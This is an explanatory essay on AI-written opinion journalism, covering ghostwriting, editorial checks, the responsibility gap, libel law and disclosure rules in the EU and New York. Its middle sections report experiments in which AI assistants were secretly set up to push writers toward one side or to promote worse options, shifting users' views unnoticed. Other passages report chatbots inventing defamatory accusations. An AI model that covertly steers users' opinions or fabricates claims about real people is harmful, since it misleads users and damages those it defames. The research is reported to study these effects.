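But the argument fails when the model supplied the reasons as well as the words, because then the byline is misleading even by Gigot's standard. It also gives editors no reason to leave out an accurate note. "The author wrote a draft of 1,500 words, and a chatbot cut it to 800" misleads nobody, and readers who don't care can ignore it. If the contributor won't explain what the chatbot did, the editor can't write such a note and has good reason to hold the article.

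## Is signing a machine's draft different from signing a ghostwriter's?

Newspapers rarely disclose that a ghostwriter drafted an op-ed, so contributors can fairly ask why a chatbot's help should be disclosed. Stanley Druckenmiller saw no reason for it, telling NOTUS that his name was on the Wall Street Journal article and that it was his message.

### The case for treating them alike

Paul Gigot, the Journal's editorial page editor, based much of his defense of Druckenmiller on this comparison. In the column extracts that Roush reprinted, Gigot pointed out that many politicians and chief executives have speechwriters or "hire a Beltway writing shop," and asked how different that was from using AI "to streamline an essay." He suspected that Druckenmiller's staff had helped with earlier articles for the Journal, and that this time AI had done their job. The important thing for Gigot was "the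 ultimate argument the author makes and stands behind."

On this view, signing an op-ed is much like signing a contract, which binds the client even though a lawyer usually drafts it. Readers aren't deceived if, as Richard Tofel believes, they already understand roughly how officials and executives get their op-eds written. They can hold Druckenmiller to his argument whether an aide or a chatbot chose the words. The online magazine UnHerd called Gigot's position "productive realism," disagreeing with him but crediting him with giving people clear terms to argue about.

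Druckenmiller's own comparison, with a calculator, is weaker. Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop* objects that a calculator can't decide what assumptions to make. A ghostwriter can, so Gigot's comparison is more accurate but also less comforting. If a speechwriter picks the reasons for a policy, the politician has to check that they are reasons the politician accepts.

Gigot worries about this with his own staff. His stricter rule for them is meant to assure readers that his writers are not "subcontracting our ideas or prose" to a machine. If a columnist can subcontract ideas by drafting with AI, an investor presumably can too.

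Tofel's point about readers also applies to only some contributors. He was writing about public officials and chief executives, most of whom no one thinks of as writers. Readers of an essay by a professor or a psychotherapist probably assume that the person wrote it. The investor Paul Graham, whom Willison (2026) quotes, gets many emails written by AI and signed by company founders. He had expected founders to write their own emails, and he says of the AI-written ones, "It feels like being lied to."

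### Objections to both practices

Gigot's comparison could be accurate without excusing machine-written drafts, because ghostwriting may be wrong too. In *AI commentaries are an abomination*, Dan Kennedy accepts that a ghostwriter talks to the signatory, who gives final approval, but he still thinks the byline deceives readers. He leans toward making newspapers disclose both ghostwriting and AI help. He also wants the disclosure to weaken the article, because he thinks an argument should count for less if the signatory couldn't be bothered to write it. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) likewise calls ghostwritten op-eds an older form of "slop," and still says papers should disclose substantial use of AI.

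Kennedy is more forgiving about speeches, because a politician has to deliver a speech and so probably engages with it more closely than with an op-ed. He also asks why nobody minded Joe Biden using his speechwriters' words in his campaign for the 1988 presidential nomination, when using the British politician Neil Kinnock's words drove him out of the race. One answer is that the speechwriters wrote for Biden and Kinnock didn't. By that standard a chatbot resembles a speechwriter, because it generates text for the person who asks. But that person can't be sure where all of the text came from, as the New York Times book reviewer Alex Preston found when an AI tool put material from The Guardian into his draft.

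Kennedy has another objection: "Writing is how I think through ideas and issues." The editors of The American Conservative gave a similar reason for banning machine-written prose. If they are right, a senator who only approves a draft has skipped the stage at which they might have discovered that they disagreed with it, whether a speechwriter or a chatbot wrote it.

Not every writer agrees that the thinking happens in the drafting. In *Terms of Centaur Service*, Rao reports that an AI-assisted essay takes him about as much high-level thinking as an unassisted one, but only an hour or two instead of seven to ten. His estimate implies that at least five hours of his ordinary writing involve little high-level thinking. That is plausible for someone who has written unassisted essays for a couple of decades and knows what he wants to say, but a person writing a first op-ed may need those hours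 to work that out. Rao is also judging his own effort, and experiments on AI assistance suggest that people do this badly.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A ghostwriter is a second person who can stop a bad article. A speechwriter who thinks a claim is false can refuse to write it, and a senator who overrules the speechwriter at least knows that somebody disagreed. Language models also decline some requests, and they will list a draft's weaknesses if asked. But a user who dislikes the answer can rephrase the request or open a new chat without anyone else finding out.

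Ghostwriters also remember what they did, so an aide can explain months later that a figure came from a committee hearing or that the senator wanted a softer second paragraph. A chatbot's saved logs may be more exact than an aide's memory, and Dartmouth's committee learned a good deal from the logs of its provost's account. Logs show what the user typed and what the chatbot returned, but they are less useful for finding out why it wrote what it did. If an editor asks a chatbot where a figure came from, it can generate a plausible explanation unrelated to how the figure got into the draft.

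An aide who invents a quotation in a senator's article can lose the job, and anyone the article libels could in principle sue the aide as well as the senator. The aide therefore has personal reasons to check the facts, which benefits readers even though they seldom learn who the ghostwriter was. When a chatbot writes the draft, only the person who signs it has something to lose if it is wrong. That person should therefore check it more carefully than a ghostwriter's draft, although people usually turn to a chatbot to save time.

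Chatbots are cheaper than ghostwriters, which supports the point Helen Jung of The Oregonian made about fairness to contributors without communications staff. At hypothetical prices of $1,000 for a ghostwritten op-ed and $20 a month for a chatbot, a nurse who wants to write about staffing on her ward could afford only the chatbot. If a paper accepts ghostwriting but bans AI, a senator can still get help with an op-ed, but the nurse can't.

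Jung's own rule would reduce this unfairness by allowing AI polishing, but it would not remove it, because the rule bars AI drafting and officials often have staff to draft for them. A paper that wanted to treat the nurse and the senator alike could refuse both ghostwritten and machine-written drafts, as Scientific American does, or ask both who or what wrote the first version.

The low price also lets everyone use the same ghostwriter. Michael Socolow, the historian of the op-ed page, said the Journal's opinion section was being "enormously devalued by making it fungible," meaning that one article could replace another. Each speechwriter works for a few clients, whose rivals hire other speechwriters with different obsessions. Millions of people use the same few language models, so a contributor who asks for a case against the Treasury's bond purchases may get much the same case as everyone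 else who asks. This could help writers who don't use AI. Spiers jokes in the subtitle of *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed* that a professional op-ed writer has less real competition if other people use AI.

### Whose ideas come out?

Gigot's defense depends on the factual claim that the signatory already held the view and AI only helped to express it. Nobody has tested this on people who write op-eds, but several research groups have tested whether AI assistance changes what people write and think, usually by secretly setting up the AI to favor one side.

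The best-known early experiment used GPT-3, a model far weaker than current ones. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, like email autocomplete. Hidden instructions made the assistant generate text arguing either that social media is good for society or that it is bad.

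Sentences written by people whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely to argue in its favor as sentences by people writing alone. An assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5% whole from the model, which suggests they weren't just accepting whatever text appeared because they were tired. Those who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned toward the assistant's side, though less than those who hurried.

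Participants then answered a survey about their own views. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in both directions, which is small for one person but would matter across millions of users.

Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Among those who disagreed with the assistant, 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% believed it had influenced their argument. Among those who agreed with it, 10% noticed the slant.

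For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people immediately after they wrote with AI suggestions, replaying each person's writing session on screen, and analyzed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began reading suggestions before they had worked out what they thought. They then judged whether they agreed with a suggestion, and built on it if they did. A topic that appeared in the suggestions was much more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

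Druckenmiller's statement that he rejected many of the AI's suggestions is therefore relevant, but it doesn't settle whether an article's ideas came from the person who signed it. People in these experiments also rejected suggestions, and a rejected suggestion can still determine what a writer thinks about next.

A larger pair of experiments, with 2,582 participants in all, tested whether telling people about the bias reduces its effect. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) gave biased suggestions to people writing about important public questions. The writers' attitudes moved toward the AI's position, and most were unaware of the bias. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that neither warning them beforehand nor explaining the bias afterward reduced the shift.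 This surprised Williams-Ceci, because both methods have worked against misinformation.

The effect appeared across topics and among people of all political leanings, and biased autocomplete moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did (Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*), probably because people using autocomplete write the biased view themselves. If so, someone who works through a draft with a chatbot before signing it may be more easily influenced than someone who receives a finished draft from a speechwriter. Four of the researchers also worked on the 2023 experiment, so this is not a fully independent replication.

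### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Op-ed contributors usually know more about their subject than survey participants do. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, is the closest test of experts and comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The study recruited 50 professional data analysts, most with an advanced degree or at least six years' experience. They worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advisory service or end it.

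According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the data alone could not settle the answer because each analyst had to make four technical choices with two defensible options each, such as whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor for each choice. The agent had to argue honestly and change its position if the data clearly went against it.

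The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

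These analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they were not confused about what they had done. Herdağdelen and colleagues can't tell whether the analysts found the agent's reasons persuasive or went along with it on questions where either answer would do. The difference matters for an op-ed because someone who only went along, unlike someone who was persuaded, may not hold the view.

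A coin flip also decided which final recommendation the agent favored, but this had a much smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. Yet the coin flips together correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The agent seems to have influenced the conclusion mainly through the technical choices that led to it. That result should be treated with some caution because it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the team registered its main analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

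The help was probably useful too. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without. But only 11 analysts worked without AI, all by choice, so the comparison is weak. Contributors who use an AI assistant might similarly make fewer mistakes in an op-ed but reach conclusions that are less their own.

Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch between influence and awareness in ordinary advice. They had 233 people consult AI advisers about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers were secretly designed to promote a worse option. In the financial scenarios, these advisers shifted preferences toward that option by up to 38 percentage points, and most participants still called them helpful (Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026)). Choosing a fitness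 tracker isn't much like arguing about the Treasury, but the experiment suggests that users' satisfaction is poor evidence that they kept control of their decisions.

The analysts' results also make Socolow's worry about interchangeable opinion more concrete. Suppose each of ten economists is equally likely to take either side of a question. If they work independently, all ten will agree about once in 500 times. If they all use a model that leans the same way, and each follows it 86% of the time, all ten will take the model's side more than one time in five (0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.22). An editor who received their op-eds would reasonably think the profession had reached a consensus. Real economists would follow a model less often on questions they care about, and models don't always lean the same way for every user, so the example shows only how much a shared leaning could increase agreement.

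### Does long experience protect a signatory?

None of these experiments tested people on views they had held for decades. Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which few people would have entrenched opinions. One explanation they give for the shift is that people without firm attitudes work out what they think partly from what they have just written. An investor with a long record of opposing government intervention in markets has much less to work out. The analysts in Anthropic's study had no history with the fictional cooperative and no reputation that depended on the answer.

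There is another reason to expect settled views to survive. Before Jakesch and colleagues added extra hidden instructions, their assistant tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side. Someone who tells an ordinary chatbot that the bond purchases are a mistake will probably get that opinion back, better worded, because the chatbot has no hidden instructions to disagree.

A machine's draft may state a stronger view than the signatory holds. Röttger and colleagues found that AI drafts made writers seem more extreme even after the writers had edited them. They also trained software that reduced the distortions writers objected to, but writers were less willing to accept the resulting text. A signatory's approval is therefore weak evidence that the draft states the signatory's view at the right strength.

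Experience also protects people's general convictions from outside influence better than it protects their particular judgments. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which researchers gave real estate agents listings with altered prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the altered prices influenced their valuations as much as they influenced undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted the influence, while most of the agents denied it and credited their professional judgment. In Anthropic's study, too, experience and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the AI agent's influence, although 50 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

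An op-ed contains both kinds of opinion. Its general position may be decades old, but the article applies it to last week's events and makes perhaps a dozen supporting claims about what caused them and what will follow. Gigot's long relationship with Druckenmiller is good evidence about the general position but much weaker evidence about who supplied each supporting claim. The same limit applies to any editor's knowledge of a contributor who drafts with AI. The experiments can show only that a particular signatory might not have noticed taking an idea from a chatbot, not that the signatory took one.

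### A test an editor could apply

An editor can ask whether the person signing the article can defend, qualify and correct each claim in it without the tool's help. Editors don't have to settle where the ideas came from, because people often take opinions from books and colleagues, and those opinions are still considered their own.

The simplest way to find out whether contributors understand what they are signing is to phone them before publication. Druckenmiller's op-ed contained the sentence "Governments defending prices against fundamentals always lose." An editor could ask a contributor who submitted that sentence whether "always" is true, since Hong Kong's government bought shares in 1998 to defend its stock market against speculators and later sold them at a profit. The contributor might defend and clarify the sentence by answering that the fundamentals were on Hong Kong's side, or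 might agree to change "always" to "usually." Either answer would show that the contributor understands the claim and its limits.

Asking the signatory to defend a claim is the least revealing part of the test, because a chatbot's draft comes with arguments the signatory can repeat. The analysts in Anthropic's study had no trouble giving reasons for their choices, but the reasons were often the agent's. It is harder for a signatory to respond to an exception the draft never mentioned, or to explain how much of the argument would still hold if one of its figures were wrong. The editor should therefore spend most of the call on those questions.

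If a contributor can't defend a claim, the editor can cut it, and if most of the claims fail, the editor can turn the article down. The editor doesn't have to detect AI use, accuse the contributor of it or get them to admit it. The editor can also still publish a nurse who needed a chatbot's help with her prose, because she can explain what happens on a night shift better than the chatbot can. Contributors who are nervous on the phone or writing in a second language may need more time or the questions in advance, though this also gives them time to consult a chatbot.

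The call doesn't replace disclosure, because a signatory who passes may still have had a machine write every sentence. It also wouldn't catch a shared influence on many contributors, since each could sincerely defend the same borrowed argument. But it is practical, because at ten minutes each, calling a week's two dozen guest essayists at The New York Times would take about four hours. Politicians would have to take the call themselves, and some of their offices would probably offer the aide who wrote the article instead.

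## Who answers for a view that nobody held?

An editor can phone a contributor and ask for a defense of each claim in an op-ed. The Los Angeles Times had no contributor to phone about the note on the Ku Klux Klan that its AI tool, Insights, put under a column in 2025. The Mississippi Free Press couldn't have reached the author of its column on the gig economy either, because that author did not exist. Yet both texts appeared in newspapers, and readers who objected had a right to complain to somebody.

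### The responsibility gap

Philosophers worried about this kind of problem long before chatbots. *The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary rule that whoever makes or operates a machine is responsible for what it does. The rule is fair as long as those people can predict the machine's behavior. But a machine that learns may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, even in principle, and Matthias concluded that they cannot then be responsible for them. He thought it unrealistic to stop using such machines, so society would face a responsibility gap, in which no person seems fairly answerable for what an automated system causes.

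The argument seems to fit Insights. Nobody at the Los Angeles Times could have predicted the exact sentence about the Klan, but the paper could have predicted that some notes would be bad. To use invented numbers, suppose it published three notes on each of 20 columns a day, and one note in a thousand was indefensible. About 22 of the year's 21,900 notes would then be indefensible, though nobody could say in advance which ones. A publisher that expects 22 such notes and checks none has still knowingly taken a risk.

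Another reply to Matthias is that a machine has no right to act on its own behalf. Insights could put sentences in a newspaper only because the company that owned the newspaper let it, so the company was responsible before the tool had written anything.

Neither reply fully closes the gap. A publisher can take every reasonable precaution and still print something awful, and it would be unfair to blame anyone for that. Blaming the model is pointless, since punishment means nothing to it. But blame is only one part of responsibility. Readers can still demand an explanation and a correction from a publisher that did nothing wrong, and newspapers have long printed corrections without first finding a culprit.

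### Can a language model assert anything?

To answer for a claim, someone must first have made it. On one influential account, associated with the philosopher Robert Brandom, asserting something means taking on a duty. If an economist asserts that tariffs will raise prices, other people may repeat the claim on her authority, and if they challenge it, she must give reasons or withdraw it. On this account, people can assert things they don't believe, so a columnist who secretly disagrees with her own column owes readers the same defense as a sincere one.

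A chatbot can appear to meet this standard because it will generate reasons or an apology when a user challenges a claim. But the apology commits it to very little, because another user who asks the same question a minute later may get the original claim, stated just as confidently.

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* that only something other people can sanction can make assertions. They accept that models trained to give correct answers may produce text that is meant to describe the world, but they think nobody can yet sanction such a model in the way that assertion requires. The opposing argument is that a commitment is a social status, which people could give a model whether or not it has anything like a mind. Developers do retrain models after complaints, which resembles a sanction. But the developer chooses whether to retrain and pays for it, so the commitment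 seems more naturally the developer's.

People can also assert things using words that a machine produced. A railway company asserts that the 8:15 is late by playing an automated announcement, and passengers who miss the train because the announcement was wrong complain to the company. Someone who signs a chatbot's draft asserts what is in it in much the same way.

Insights was stranger, because the newspaper showed readers an argument and declined to assert it. On its page about the tool, the Los Angeles Times says that its editorial staff has no part in creating the analysis and that the tool's purpose is to give readers "additional perspectives." A newspaper can reasonably decline to endorse a perspective, but declining to assert the facts in it is harder to justify. The Klan note included a factual claim that some local histories describe the Klan in a certain way, and readers who doubted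 that such histories exist needed someone to ask.

### Holding the view, explaining it and paying for it

"Responsible" can mean that someone holds the view, that they must explain it, or that they bear the cost if it turns out to be false or harmful. A columnist who writes her own column usually does all three, though her employer shares the cost. With machine-written opinion, different people may do each of these, or nobody may:

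| | The Insights note | The column by an invented author |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory | None, since Gustavo Arellano signed only the column above it | Does not exist, and the real sender is out of reach |
| Section editor | Had no say over the note | Must explain why it ran |
| Owner or publisher | Chose the tool, so must explain the note and pay for any harm | Pays for any harm |
| Tool supplier | Owes the paper an honest account of the tool's faults | Probably did not know the column existed |

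No one in the table clearly holds either view. The person behind the Mississippi column may have believed every word of it, but readers have no way to find out.

Kevin Edwards, who edits opinion at the Mississippi Free Press, took on the duty to explain when he told readers that the mistake was his. Nobody needed to know his views on gig work to hold him responsible, because he had chosen the column.

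In Los Angeles the owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, gave the explanation, although he had read neither the column nor the note. The newspaper's journalists may have been more involved with the tool than the disclaimer suggests. According to Reilly, Soon-Shiong told CNN that an editorial review process had helped establish the scale Insights used to rate articles. So people had reviewed part of the method, then let the tool publish without reviewing the results. It would still be unfair to make Arellano's editors defend notes they had no power to remove. Whoever could have stopped the text should have to explain it, which here means the owner and the team he put in charge.

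A tool supplier knows things that its customers can't easily find out, such as how often its system invents a source. If it hides this information, it deserves much of the blame for what follows. But the Los Angeles Times asked for opposing views on its columns, and when a supplier delivers what a newspaper ordered, the newspaper still decides whether to read it before printing it.

Lawmakers could also create a new legal entity to hold liable. In July 2026, Delaware officials presented a plan for a legal structure called the AIC, which would give corporate personhood to autonomously run firms (Claims Journal, 2026). If such a firm ran a news site, a person it libeled could presumably sue it, and might win damages if the founders had left money in the firm. But that person still wouldn't find anyone who had held the view or could explain it.

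### An editorial that no board member agrees with

Newspapers were already publishing views that no individual needed to hold. Imagine an editorial board of three people discussing a new stadium. They agree that the paper should support it only if the city can afford it, it would create jobs and the traffic would be tolerable. Then they vote on each point:

| | Affordable? | Jobs? | Tolerable traffic? | Personally in favor? |
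|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each point passes by two votes to one, so the editorial supports a stadium that all three members oppose. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. A real board would probably notice and start again, but it could publish the editorial in good conscience. If a resident calls to complain, two members can defend each of the three points, and all three agreed to be bound by the votes.

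A newspaper can answer for a view that nobody believes, but only if people have considered the reasons and accepted the result. Insights had no such people, so comparing it to an editorial doesn't justify it.

A collective byline doesn't guarantee that there are real people behind it. Tobitt records that Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites, admitted that until May 2026 it had used bylines that did not identify real people. It now publishes collective work under names such as "VegOut Editorial Team" and says that human editors review and approve articles. Futurism found that the network still appeared to be publishing fully AI-generated articles under those names, including personal essays, although a team can share an opinion but not one person's life experiences.

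### Is publishing enough?

All this suggests that a publisher must answer for any text it publishes, even if nobody on its staff wrote, read or believed it.

The main argument for the rule is that the publisher could have kept the text from being published, usually more easily than anyone else. The publisher also earns money from it. And if only people who had read a text were responsible for it, publishers could escape responsibility by not reading it, which is the decision that caused the trouble at the Los Angeles Times.

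One objection to the rule is that newspapers publish many opinions they reject, and John Oakes wanted an op-ed page partly to do this. If printing Senator Tom Cotton's call for troops had obliged The New York Times to defend sending troops, the paper would have had good reason to publish only senators it agreed with. Websites also carry more reader comments than anyone could check in advance, and it seems harsh to make the publisher answer for each one.

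The objection about disagreement is correct in one respect, since a newspaper can publish an opinion without holding it. But the newspaper must still explain why it thought the opinion worth printing, correct any false statements and make amends for harm it should have prevented. The Times could have done all of that for the Cotton op-ed without agreeing with any of it.

A reader comment has a person behind it who can defend or withdraw it, but a machine-written note doesn't, so the whole duty to explain the note falls on the publisher. A publisher with too many notes to read can publish fewer. The rule is hardest on a newspaper that someone has deceived, as in Mississippi. That newspaper deserves less blame than the person who deceived it, but it still owes readers an explanation because they can't get one from anybody else.

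### When an opinion can be libel

*Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) is the leading American case on when an opinion can be libelous. A high school wrestling coach in Ohio had testified at a hearing about a brawl at a meet. A sports columnist wrote that anyone who had been at the meet knew in his heart that the coach had lied under oath. The newspaper defended the statement as opinion.

The Supreme Court refused to create a separate privilege for opinion. The coach could sue because a court could determine whether he had lied. Adding "in my opinion" to "Jones is a liar" changes nothing, because readers will assume the writer knows facts that show Jones lied. Statements that imply no provable fact are still protected, so a columnist can safely call a mayor's budget a disgrace.

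A careful writer will usually state the facts behind an opinion so that readers can judge it for themselves. This works only if the facts are true, and a language model can introduce a false one without the signatory noticing. Someone who asks a chatbot for a forceful column against the mayor's budget may get an invented contract with the mayor's brother as supporting evidence, which could turn legally safe criticism into libel.

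English law, unlike *Milkovich*, has an explicit test of whether anyone held the view. The Defamation Act 2013 provides a defense of honest opinion, which fails if the person suing shows that the defendant did not hold the opinion. When a newspaper publishes someone else's opinion, the defense fails if the newspaper knew, or ought to have known, that the author did not hold it. A newspaper that published its own tool's output could lose this defense. A language model isn't a person, so a judge might well treat the newspaper as the author, and a notice disclaiming any judgment on the view would be evidence that the newspaper did not hold it. English courts do not appear to have ruled on this yet.

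### Whose state of mind counts?

Public officials and public figures who sue for libel in the United States must also prove "actual malice." The term means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite.

The actual malice test comes from *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), which was about words the newspaper had not written. Civil rights campaigners had bought a full-page advertisement that contained some errors about events in Montgomery, Alabama. Four ministers listed as endorsing it said they had never agreed to do so. Articles in the Times's own files contradicted parts of the advertisement, but the Supreme Court held that this did not prove actual malice, because the test depended on the state of mind of the people responsible for publishing the advertisement.

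A language model trained on articles that contradict its output is in some ways like the Times's files. It may contain the right information, but courts have no settled way to treat that as anybody's knowledge, so a plaintiff would have to look at what people at the paper knew or suspected. Suppose Insights had falsely accused a city councilor of taking bribes. No one at the paper had read the note, so no one knew it was false or doubted it. The paper would be in much more danger if an editor had read it, wondered whether it was true and let it through, so on its face the test rewards publishers for not reviewing what they publish.

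This advantage has limits. In 1989 the Supreme Court accepted that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice, although merely failing to investigate does not. The councilor's lawyer could argue that publishing thousands of unread notes from a tool known to invent things is deliberate avoidance. And if the paper left the note up after the councilor complained, or let the tool repeat the accusation, it could no longer claim ignorance.

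Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence. A shop owner libeled in a note that no editor had read could point out that three minutes of an editor's time would have prevented it. If the libel appeared in a column by an invented author, the owner could cite the dead links in the author's email signature as evidence of negligence.

### Section 230 and the lawsuits so far

In the United States, Section 230, part of a 1996 law, often protects websites from libel claims. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that "another" content provider supplied, so a newspaper is generally not liable for a libelous reader comment on its site. Section 230 does not apply to print.

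A publisher's own AI output probably falls outside this protection, because nobody else supplied it. Under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as its provider. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* found that no court had explicitly extended the immunity to text from generative AI, and the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why it doesn't cover such text in Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* In *Bouck*, a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's AI tools can make the platform a creator of unlawful content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cautions that this ruling isn't binding and came before any finding of fact.

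The Los Angeles Times could argue that the outside companies involved in Insights were the other provider. That argument might be long, because accounts differ on which system wrote what. It would probably fail, since the newspaper commissioned the notes and decided where to put them.

The best-known lawsuits over AI libel are against AI companies, not newspapers. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false embezzlement accusation against the radio host Mark Walters. The journalist who received it had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, did not believe the accusation and never published it. That reasoning would be little help to a newspaper that printed such a claim.

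The activist Robby Starbuck settled a case against Meta the same year, four months after filing it, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026) recounts. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is seeking more than $100 million from Google. It alleges that an AI Overview, a summary shown above search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive practices. Customers canceled contracts, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, which also notes that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal have accused AI platforms of harming their brands by attributing generated text to them.

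The most detailed ruling so far came in Starbuck's later case against Google, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), which a Delaware judge refused to dismiss on July 24. Starbuck complains of 22 outputs, including false accusations of sexual assault, and Google does not contend that any of them is true. He first alerted the company in December 2023. An employee corresponded with him but resigned two months later, writing that she had tried to help without success. He then wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 outputs date from August 14 or later. That timing could help him prove actual malice, although the judge had not seen what the letters said.

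The case also shows that a chatbot's output about itself is awkward evidence. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI produced text to the effect that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 people and had been engineered to be biased against him. Google replied that he could hardly rely on that text when most of his complaint is about the chatbot's errors.

Adams decided very little about AI. In Delaware, a complaint survives a motion to dismiss if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. Google assumed for this motion that an AI output can be defamatory, and Adams expressly took no position on whether such claims are viable.

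A Munich court went further in June 2026, when it treated AI Overviews as Google's own speech and issued a temporary injunction against false statements about two local publishers, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*. Google's AI had confused the publishers with shady firms and linked them to scams, although none of the cited sources did. Google is challenging the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). If the ruling stands, a publisher in Germany would struggle to deny responsibility for what its AI tool writes.

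### Europe's choice between a label and an editor

Libel law deals with false statements about particular people, but the European Union has a broader rule about disclosure. Under Article 50(4) of its AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission approved its interpretation on July 20, 2026, in *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Publishers can also follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*.

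The rule covers opinion, because the Commission describes informing the public as communicating "knowledge, opinions or facts." Its list of public-interest subjects includes politics, public health and economic developments open to debate.

But there is an exemption that matters a great deal to newspapers. No label is necessary if a person has reviewed the text, or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission sets a fairly high standard for this review:

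- Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance, and must at least check the facts.
- A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval doesn't count, and neither does simply having an editorial policy.
- If anyone uses AI to change the substance after an editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies.
- Readers should be able to find out easily who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

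The economist mentioned earlier used a chatbot to cut 1,500 words on tariffs to 800. If the newspaper's editors then checked the article properly, the newspaper could legally publish it in the EU without a label. If the newspaper later used an AI tool to shorten the approved article for its app, and nobody reviewed the result, the shortened version would need a label.

The newspaper might not have the duty to disclose. The Act places it on the "deployer," meaning whoever decides how to use the AI system. The Commission excludes those who only receive or distribute AI text without authority over how it was generated. For a guest column, the deployer therefore seems to be the contributor, unless they wrote in a purely personal capacity. Contributors rarely control what appears beside their byline, so in practice a label would still depend on the newspaper.

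A column by an invented author could also qualify for the exemption, because the exemption depends on whether an editor checked the article and the publisher takes responsibility for it, not on whether the author exists. The column would not qualify if editors merely assumed its facts were right.

Assuming the Los Angeles Times foresees readers in the EU, Insights would need a label under these rules because nobody reviewed the notes. Insights already had a label, so the newspaper could have published the same note about the Klan, with the same button, and complied with Article 50(4).

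The rule is weak because it lets publishers choose between labeling machine-written text and having someone check it, and labeling is much cheaper. The rule still does some good, because a publisher that dislikes labels has a good reason to employ an editor, who can catch a bad argument. But a publisher that doesn't mind labels can go on printing text that nobody has read.

### New York's bill

No American state yet has a comparable rule for news in force. New York came closest in June 2026, when its legislature passed the FAIR News Act, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to sign or veto the bill, and she had done neither by October 1, when the R Street Institute published *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026).

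The bill would require a conspicuous label on news media content that AI has "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created." The attorney general could seek fines of $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for later ones, or ask a court to stop publication. The bill's reported terms do not exempt opinion pages.

The original version of New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) was more ambitious than the final one, which dropped a section on overseeing AI systems. Like the EU's rule, the final bill would require nothing of a tool like Insights beyond the label it already had.

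The bill may have little effect because it also exempts from labeling any content eligible for copyright, and American copyright protects work with enough human authorship. In its *NY Legislative Update*, the New York State Broadcasters Association expects nearly everything its members broadcast to qualify, though it still opposes the bill. A signatory who had rejected many of a chatbot's suggestions and rewritten others might well hold copyright in the result. R Street objects that editors would have to decide this case by case and would be fined if they got it wrong.

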